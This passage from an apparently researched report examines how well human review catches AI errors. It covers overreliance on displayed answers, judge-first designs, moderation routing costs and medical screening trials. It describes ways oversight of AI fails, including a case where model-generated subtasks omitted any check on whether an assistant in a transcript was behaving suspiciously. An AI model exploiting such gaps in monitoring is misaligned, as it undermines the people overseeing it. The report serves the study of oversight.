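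The averages combine very different results from different tasks. Both displays raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. The candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on web-search questions, where the assistant had no access to search and raters may have trusted its list instead of looking things up. On detailed plans for a household robot, accuracy rose for safe plans but fell for unsafe ones, which matter more in a safety check. Raters without help correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 84.9% when shown subtasks and 81.2% when shown candidate answers.

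Routing did not eliminate the losses from assistance. Shi and colleagues fed individual raters' assisted answers into a system that picked the answer of whichever was more confident, the rater or the model. Most of the gains on questions the model had got right disappeared, because the system was already keeping the model's answer on most questions. On questions the model had got wrong, a loss of 7.2 points remained with candidate answers and 1.7 points with subtasks, though the 1.7-point loss could be chance.

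Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so differences between the groups of raters may account for part of the change. But the drop of about 15 points on the model's errors is large and appears with both displays.

Xu and colleagues had earlier shown raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with explanations. On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, raters' individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The gain was larger and more reliable on questions the model had got right (17.4 points) than on those it had got wrong (5.3 points, which could be due to chance). Raters tended to focus on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

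Unlike in Shi and colleagues' work, raters' accuracy on the model's errors did not fall in this study, perhaps because lay raters were seldom right on these questions to begin with. The combined system was right 69.3% of the time, the same as with unaided raters.

Dividing questions into subtasks also gave uneven results in Xu and colleagues' study. Accuracy rose by 25 points on long reading passages and fell by 42 points on graduate-level science, though both figures rest on a handful of questions. Accuracy did not change on transcripts in which an AI assistant might be behaving suspiciously. For these, the model had divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never included a subtask for checking whether the assistant was acting suspiciously.

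### Confirmation bias

A reviewer might question the model rather than just read its answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in *Confirmation bias*, named after the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They recorded a guess first, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked before giving a final answer. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

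Participants' accuracy improved from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by adopting the model's direct answer every time. On the 192 questions where that answer was wrong, they were right 72 times, or 38%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

In 20 of those 72 cases, the success had little to do with the participants' scrutiny, because the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and stuck to it. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. People can therefore catch a model's errors by questioning it, but here they did so in only about a fifth of the cases where it was needed.

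Half the participants first read arguments by the model for both options. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more often right when the model was wrong. Overall they scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Their probability estimates were less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329. Reading both sides seems to have made people doubt the model more without making them much better at judging when to doubt it, which is close to what Jain and colleagues found with their debate display.

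In a second experiment, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then did their own research online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. This looks inconsistent with the fact-checking study, where search results and quotations did no harm. The difference may be that these participants already had an answer in mind when they searched, whereas the fact-checkers who benefited saw evidence without a verdict. No experiment has yet compared the two situations on the same questions.

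Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from an influential 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model beat both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy is sensible and can produce that advantage without any skill at spotting errors, but only as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

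### Telling reviewers that the model passed a case on

Under selective review, reviewers can infer that the model was unsure about any case they receive. An operator can tell them this while withholding the model's answer. Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues tested such messages in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022). According to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026), Bondi's team found that telling people about the deferral without revealing the model's prediction can improve their performance.

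This fits the display experiments. The notice warns the reviewer to take care but gives no answer to anchor on. The DeepMind raters who saw a low confidence score alongside a verdict had much the same warning, but the verdict still misled them.

Gao, Pang and colleagues go further and optimise the display itself. In the usual theory of learning to defer, a reviewer's error rate is fixed, but in theirs it depends on what the reviewer sees. The system decides both whether to route each case to a reviewer and what to display. An operator could then show evidence on one kind of case and nothing on another, but the system needs data to learn how people respond to each display on each kind of case.

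Another idea is to show reviewers a description instead of an answer. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, propose that a model reading a chest X-ray write a short note on what is visible and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. They did not test this on doctors. Because a note mentions only some of what is visible, it could also steer a reader almost as firmly as a diagnosis.

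### Judging first and seeing the answer second

If reviewers anchor on an answer because they see it too early, the obvious remedy is to make them commit to their own judgment first. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 that such techniques can reduce overreliance, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing the judge-first technique for AI oversight.

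In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised test with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Half saw the AI's recommendation before listening. The others classified each recording on their own, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

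All the participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. The AI was wrong on every recording in the last block, so the physicians overrode 58.3% of its errors. Those who judged each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation overrode 52.1% of the errors, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 physicians in each group, the 12.5-point gap has a standard error of about seven points, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm and no evidence that it protects against the AI's errors.

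The accuracy of the physicians' first judgments showed no significant decline across the four blocks, and in the last three it was higher than their accuracy after seeing the recommendation. They had often reached the right answer and then changed it. Schlicker and colleagues found that physicians' confidence in their own classifications fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Because they believed the system was 96% accurate, they apparently doubted themselves when they disagreed with it.

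After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, the number rose to 18.

Recchia and colleagues' experiment suggests the same. Every participant recorded a guess before talking to the model, but on average they then raised the probability they gave to the model's answer from 53% to 81%. The experiment had no group that skipped the guess, so it cannot show whether guessing first reduced the shift.

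The heart-sound study is limited because the blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched traces make it hard to say what caused the poor results in the last one. Its physicians also saw every case and had reason to think the AI was excellent, whereas in selective review, reviewers can be told that the model was unsure. Judging first may work better when reviewers know this.

An operator could also stop asking reviewers to reconcile their own answers with the model's. The system would instead record each reviewer's independent judgment, compare it with the model's and send disagreements to another person. In the fact-checking data, raters without help disagreed with the model on about 42% of the doubtful sentences, all of which would need a second reviewer. The first rater agreed with the model on 38.5% of its errors, and those would still get through.

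### When reviewers know that an AI made the mistake

In all these experiments the AI's answers differed from what a human colleague might have written, so it's hard to tell whether people deferred to the content or to its source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated the two in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, which the teachers could then revise. They varied only whether the score was labeled as coming from an AI or a person, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient.

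According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 working teachers in Greece took part. In one exercise, the student had four of five parts right and deserved an eight, but the score on the page was five, a mistake anyone could see by adding up the marks.

The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports how far teachers' revised marks were from the marks the work deserved. When the original score was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger under the AI label. For example, an average error of one mark after a harsh human score would become about 1.2 marks after the same score with the AI label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

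The label alone therefore changed how professionals corrected a plain mistake in their own field. The effect was moderate and appeared in only one direction, so teachers did not always defer to the machine. But the direction matters to students, who lose marks when a harsh score stands. An operator should measure overreliance separately for each kind of error, such as wrong refusals and wrong approvals, because an average could hide it.

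### Choosing a display

When a question has a short answer that reviewers can check against sources, the evidence favours showing them the sources without the model's answer. The benefit may fade with practice, but showing only the sources did no measurable harm in either round of fact-checking. A model's reasoning and confidence scores should not be shown with its verdict just because the model produces them.

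Whatever the display, the operator should measure $a_W$ as well as average accuracy. It can do this by mixing routed answers of known correctness into the reviewers' ordinary work. A test needs about 140 wrong answers under each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in the fact-checking study, from 61.5% to 45%. If the model is wrong on 40% of the answers it routes, that means 350 answers per display. A test that contained only errors would need fewer answers, but reviewers would soon learn to reject everything.

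It is unclear whether reviewers should know that the model was unsure, and whether, when they do know, it helps to have them judge the question before seeing the model's answer. One experiment could easily test both by telling half the reviewers about the deferral and asking half of each group to answer before they see the model's answer.

Long answers are harder to check independently. A reviewer can check the name of a fund without seeing the model's answer, but checking a ten-page report means reading the model's conclusions and its reasons for them. Breaking the report into separate claims and showing the sources for each would make the task more like fact-checking, but reviewers could easily miss something the report left out.

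## Costs and results in moderation, medicine and data labelling

The fourth premise is that human review is worth the work it takes. Testing this requires separately measuring how accurate the decisions are, how much work the reviewers do, and what happens to the people affected. Most studies measure only accuracy, using stored data with known answers. A few also measure the reviewers' work, and very few track what happens to the people affected.

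### Routing posts to moderators

Online platforms receive far more posts than moderators can read, so moderators need a way to choose which ones to review. A router's accuracy or AUROC doesn't show how well it uses their time. Kivlichan, Liu and Lin (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, therefore proposed scoring the model and the moderators together at a given review capacity.

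Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) assign a cost to that capacity in *LLM Performance Predictors*. In their system, a language model decides whether a post breaks a particular rule and replies with one of four codes, which mean: "yes", "no", the post gives too little evidence to decide, or the rule is unclear.

The system then collects several confidence signals, including the probabilities the model gave to its possible replies, its stated confidence, and whether it used either of the "unclear" codes. An error predictor combines them into one score, the estimated chance that the model's decision is right. The predictor is a ridge regression, a weighted sum of the signals with a penalty that keeps the weights small. It was trained on about 3,500 labelled decisions.

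The two "unclear" codes also indicate who should handle each post. Posts with too little evidence go to senior reviewers. Posts that expose a gap in the rules go to the people who write the rules, and a clearer rule could make many later reviews unnecessary.

Combining signals helped some models much more than others. For GPT-4o-mini on English texts, AUROC rose from 0.84 with the best single signal to 0.93 with the combined signals. For GPT-4o, it stayed at about 0.91. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on short videos, the combined signals had a lower AUROC than a single signal (0.68 against 0.75).

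### Recalculating the savings

Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of an error. They based the cost of a review on reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error on the business a company would lose when undetected errors drove customers away.

Their text test had about 900 decisions, of which 135 were wrong. For GPT-4o-mini, they report that the expected cost was 132 dollars with the best single signal and 38 dollars with the predictor, which also reduced the number of decisions sent to people from 331 to 148. Releasing every decision without review would have cost 127 dollars.

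The 38 dollars cannot be the full cost. If 135 errors cost 127 dollars, each error costs about 94 cents and each review about 60 cents, so the 148 reviews alone cost 89 dollars.

The problem is in the cost formula. Let $m$ be the number of errors that escape review, $k$ the number that reviewers catch and $u$ the number of right decisions they check unnecessarily. With $C$ as the price of a review and $E$ as the cost of an error, the published formula is

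$$E\,m + (C-E)\,k + C\,u$$

An error that a reviewer catches is already missing from the first term. Subtracting $E$ for it in the second term credits the same benefit twice. Review costs plus missed errors come to

$$E\,m + C\,(k+u)$$

The cost can be recalculated from the published figures, which imply that for GPT-4o-mini, reviewers would catch about 95 errors and miss 40. The missed errors would cost 38 dollars and the reviews 89 dollars, for a total of 127 dollars, the same as having no review.

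The table repeats the recalculation for all seven models in the text test. Never reviewing costs 127 dollars in every row.

| Model | Decisions sent to people | Reported cost (dollars) | Recalculated cost (dollars) | Recalculated cost with the best single signal (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 148 | 38 | 127 | 229 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 162 | 41 | 133 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 151 | 51 | 134 | 183 |
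| GPT-4.1-mini | 212 | 45 | 150 | 176 |
| Qwen3 14B | 205 | 56 | 153 | 138 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 238 | 69 | 170 | 201 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 227 | 77 | 170 | 219 |

The predictor still costs less than the best single signal for six of the seven models, but at these prices it never costs less than having no review. The same is true for the nine models in the video test, where having no review costs 42 dollars and the predictor costs between 42 and 64 dollars.

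These are estimates, because the published figures are not entirely consistent. The extended version of the study, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), gives 150 errors in the text test instead of 135, which would lower GPT-4o-mini's recalculated cost to about 123 dollars. It also lists relative costs for that model of 78, 38 and 178 when a review costs 0.4, 0.64 and 0.9 times as much as an error. If the system sends the same decisions to people each time, a higher review price cannot make the total fall, as it does here from 78 to 38.

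Because of the double credit, the published formula also makes a review appear worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeds 32%, whereas the cost rule for a perfect reviewer requires 64%. The formula therefore favours sending too many decisions to people, and a threshold chosen with the corrected formula might save money.

How much this would save depends on the cost of an error. The 94 cents covers lost business but not harm to anyone who sees a post about self-harm that should have been removed. If an error cost 5 dollars, never reviewing would cost 675 dollars, and the same 148 reviews would cut the total to about 290 dollars.

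That figure, like the rest of this comparison, assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, because no human moderators took part. At the original prices, GPT-4o-mini's cost would rise from $127 to about $145 if reviewers missed a fifth of the errors sent to them.

### Labelling medical reports

Labelling is similar to moderation, but the labels often feed into research or patient records, so mistakes can spread. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) describes a system the researchers built to label radiologists' written reports on MRI scans of the lower spine. It gives each report 18 labels, which record whether each of three kinds of narrowing is present at each of six places.

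The model is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, so patients' reports can stay on site. For each label, the model gives one probability in its answer, and a small classifier calculates another from the model's internal activations. The system averages the two to choose the label. It uses the classifier's probability to decide which labels to send to people, starting with those closest to 50%.

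Strong and colleagues call their method guided deferral because the reviewer also receives advice. The model provides its best reasons for and against the condition being present, a conclusion and a probability. In one example, a report describes a narrowed opening that presses on a nerve but never names the condition. The model cites both facts and gives a probability of 60%.

In a pilot, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spine specialists, judged the 30 least certain of 540 labels. They answered first without help and saw the model's advice only if their answer differed from the model's. They could then change their answer.

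All 20 were more accurate after seeing the advice, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their minds depended on whether the model was right, so they were not simply deferring to it. They did better than the physicians in the previous section's heart-sound experiment, who also judged first but often abandoned correct answers. The balanced advice may explain the difference, though no experiment has compared the two formats directly.

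Under this design, however, a participant who made the same mistake as the model never saw the reasons against it. The participants also all judged the same 30 labels, so the pilot provides little evidence of how well the advice would work on other reports.

When 30 of 540 labels go to people, the model handles the other 94% alone. On stored data, its accuracy on the labels it kept was 99.7%, averaged over all possible shares of labels sent to people. This is less impressive than it looks because about 95% of the labels in this collection are "absent", so a system that always answered "absent" would be right about 95% of the time without ever finding a patient with the condition.

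The same imbalance can hide poor calibration. Nearly all the predictions fall in the bin with the lowest probabilities, so that bin dominates the expected calibration error (ECE). Strong and colleagues therefore give every bin some weight, however few cases it holds. With $M$ bins, $n$ cases and $n_b$ cases in bin $b$, the weight is

$$w_b = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{n_b}{n} + \frac{\gamma}{M}$$

They set $\gamma$ at 0.3. Suppose 500 of 540 predictions fall in the lowest of ten bins, where the gap between probability and frequency is 0.01, and the other 40 fall in the remaining nine bins, where the gap is 0.30. The ordinary ECE is 0.03, which looks excellent, but the adjusted ECE is 0.10. For the model's activation-based probabilities, the actual ordinary ECE was 0.01 and the adjusted ECE was 0.08.

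### Screening research abstracts

The imbalance is even stronger in systematic reviews, where researchers search thousands of abstracts for the few relevant studies. High accuracy can be misleading here. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 abstracts, 200 are relevant. A model confidently excludes 8,000, and people read the other 2,000, which saves 80% of the reading.

If 99.5% of the model's exclusions are correct, it still excludes 40 relevant studies, a fifth of the total. To lose no more than ten, it would have to be correct 99.875% of the time. Under the audit rule given earlier, confirming that rate would take about 2,400 checks with no errors. That is more than the 2,000 abstracts people were already going to read, and it would cut the saving from 80% to 56%.

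The labour saved in screening therefore means little unless we also know what share of relevant studies the system finds. The audit is still worthwhile if a team will use the same model and threshold for many similar searches, because the work of auditing is spread over all of them.

### Medical images in stored collections

Much of the medical evidence for selective review comes from image classifiers tested on old scans. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict errors from the combined confidence of several image classifiers and the uncertainty of their combined prediction. Across 12 collections of scans, the network reduced a standard measure of error at different levels of coverage by an average of 68%.

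Such an improvement can come from a difference of only a few images. One dataset for detecting bleeding in the head had about 30 test images. With five classifiers, DEGRE rejected two images and classified 26 of the other 28 correctly. The standard method rejected five and classified 23 of the other 25 correctly. Both methods left two errors among the accepted images, so DEGRE's advantage at these thresholds was three fewer images for a radiologist to read.

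Sending many more cases to human reviewers can still leave a high error rate. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a system that sent 30% of its chest X-ray findings to specialists. This cut balanced error, the average of the error rates for patients with and without a condition, by a reported 7 to 9 percentage points, or 25 to 36%. Balanced error on the findings the system kept was therefore probably still close to 20%.

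Both studies show that the scores can be used to find difficult scans, which supports the first premise. But neither study had radiologists judge the rejected cases, so they don't measure what radiologists would add or what their time would cost.

### A screening trial that followed patients

The strongest evidence on how sorting cases by a machine's score affects outcomes comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that tested an image model rather than a language model. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

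The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The other figures in the table come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

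| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading work | 44% less | – |

The drop from 93 interval cancers to 82 could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did, since the results rule out an increase above about 18%. The improvement in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant.

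Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, which the published percentages put at about 338 compared with 262. That group had only 11 fewer cancers found between screenings, so many of the 76 extra cancers probably would not have come to light within two years. Some may have been dangerous tumours caught early and others may never have caused harm, but a two-year follow-up cannot show which are which.

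MASAI had the best balance of workload and results of any study here, since radiologists did much less work and patients did at least about as well. But it avoided the main danger of selective review, that nobody checks a confident error, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The software's score decided only which mammograms got a second reader. The software's markings also helped the radiologists, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from sorting the mammograms by score.

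The closest equivalent for language models would be a workplace where two people already check each answer. MASAI's results suggest trying one reviewer for low-risk cases there, but they don't support going from one reviewer to none.

### Language models in clinics

In the largest trial of a language model in the available clinical evidence, clinicians made the decisions and the model checked them, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied 16 Kenyan clinics where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients. The model, which Michigan Public (2026) identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the officers' electronic notes in the background.

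The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the model and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the model group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the result was compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the model helped patients. Independent reviewers found no serious harm caused by the model.

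Experts who read 2,000 of the officers' records were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of officers who had the model. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the checks did not noticeably slow the officers down.

An earlier evaluation in Kenya, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found much the same. Clinicians using the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to physicians who read the records, but patients did not report significantly better outcomes. Because the physicians worked from written records, the lower error counts may partly reflect better notes rather than better care. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement in treatment is hard to detect in their outcomes.

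Agweyu and colleagues also examined 1,000 cases in which the model raised its most serious alert. Experts rated its advice as safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Yet officers followed the advice completely in only 195 cases and partly in 573. In 716 cases, the experts considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified. At least 634 of those cases involved sound advice, since only 82 of the 1,000 involved advice rated neutral or worse. The main problem in these cases was that officers relied too little on the model, whereas most of the experiments described earlier found overreliance.

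Clinicians can also accept bad advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study in 16 Kenyan clinics in which a model gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of consultations. Clinicians adopted them fully or partly in 59% of those cases, or about 4.6% of all consultations. The most common problem was recommending an inappropriate drug, followed by leaving out an important possible diagnosis. A follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result.

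The model in the randomised trial cost four cents per patient. The researchers' best estimate was that it prevented about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, so using the model would cost about 8 dollars per failure prevented. This excludes the cost of installing and running the system, and the true number of failures prevented could be zero.

Each check costs four cents, so there is little reason to limit the model to certain patients. It can check every decision and interrupt the clinician only when it finds a problem. No case is then skipped because someone was confident, but the clinician still has to judge whether each alert is right.

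### Review that loosens with volume

An operator can also loosen review as the number of cases grows, regardless of confidence scores. Suppose an AI prescribes acne treatments from a short list of creams and gels. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

A real pilot program in Utah, which lets Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions, follows a similar schedule. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 cases as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system also passes complex cases to clinicians, so the program combines scheduled and selective review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic limits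 the system to 191 common drugs.

The audit rule shows how much such a schedule can establish if physicians find no errors at all:

| Schedule | Cases reviewed without an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Acne example, end of approval in advance | 100 | 3% |
| Acne example, end of full review | 500 | 0.6% |
| Utah renewals, end of approval in advance | 250 | 1.2% |
| Utah renewals, end of full review | 1,250 | 0.24% |

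An error rate of up to 3% might be acceptable for acne creams when a physician will soon review each decision anyway, but it would be far too high for a drug whose useful dose is close to a dangerous one. A schedule based on volume therefore depends heavily on limiting the system to low-risk treatments.

Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the 250 advance reviews as a requirement for each class of drug. This prevents a good record on a common, simple drug from being used as evidence that the system can handle one it has rarely dealt with.

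Reviewing every early case avoids the problem of selective labels because physicians see confident decisions as well as doubtful ones, so they can find confident errors and measure how common they are. A weekly sample later does the same on a smaller scale. With 20 cases a week and an error rate of 1%, physicians would have an 18% chance of finding at least one error in a given week. If a model update raised the error rate to 5%, the chance would be 64%.

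Like any random audit, the weekly sample catches few errors directly. Routing by confidence finds more for the same amount of work if the confidence score helps predict errors. Review after the fact also comes too late to stop a patient from taking the wrong drug, though it may still limit the harm.

The two methods work well in sequence. By the end of full review in the acne example, the operator has 500 representative decisions with a physician's verdict on each. It can use them to test whether the confidence score identifies the errors and, if there are enough errors, to set a threshold. It can then use the weekly sample to check whether that threshold still works.

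Price is one reason to loosen review. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, according to Mondaq, and two minutes of review by a physician earning $120 an hour would cost that much.

### What cheaper models change

Human time is already the main cost in many of these systems. Suppose a model costs 4 cents per answer, as in the Kenyan trial, and a human review costs 2 dollars. If people review 200 of 1,000 answers, the model costs 40 dollars and the reviews cost 400 dollars. Cutting the model's price by 90% would reduce the total by only 8%, and review would then make up 99% of it.

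Cheaper models make it more attractive to have another model check an answer before a person sees it. Suppose a second model checks the 200 routed answers and clears 100 of them for release, saving 200 dollars in reviews. Each wrong answer it clears costs 20 dollars, a loss that a perfect reviewer would have prevented.

| Price of one model check (dollars) | Cost of 200 checks (dollars) | Wrong answers it can clear before the saving is gone |
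|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 8 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

Cutting the second model's cost from 50 cents to four cents nearly doubles the number of mistakes it can make before it costs more than it saves. Cutting it further to zero makes almost no difference, because by then the cost comes from the errors the model lets through. Routed answers contain many errors. In the example from the section on when handing over pays, 90 of the 200 were wrong. A second model that approved a quarter of those 90 would release about 22 errors at a cost of roughly 450 dollars, more than twice what it saved in reviews.

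Cheap checks may be more useful on answers that would otherwise go unreviewed. In the same example, the other 800 answers contain 60 confident errors. Suppose a second model disagrees with 15 of these errors and with 74 of the right answers, proportions close to those for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in Shi and colleagues' tests. Sending all 89 disagreements to people would cost 178 dollars, and perfect reviewers would prevent 300 dollars' worth of errors.

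The 800 checks would cost 400 dollars at 50 cents each, and the operator would lose money. They would cost 32 dollars at four cents each, and the operator would gain 90 dollars. Falling prices can make it affordable to look for confident errors, although 45 of the 60 would still get through because both models made the same mistake.

Lower prices also encourage people to use models for more work. If a company goes from 1,000 to 10,000 answers a day but still has only enough reviewers for 200, the share they can check falls from 20% to 2%. By the gain formula, those reviewers can raise overall accuracy by at most two percentage points. The company can hire more reviewers, improve the score, or reserve its reviewers for the answers where a mistake would do the most damage.
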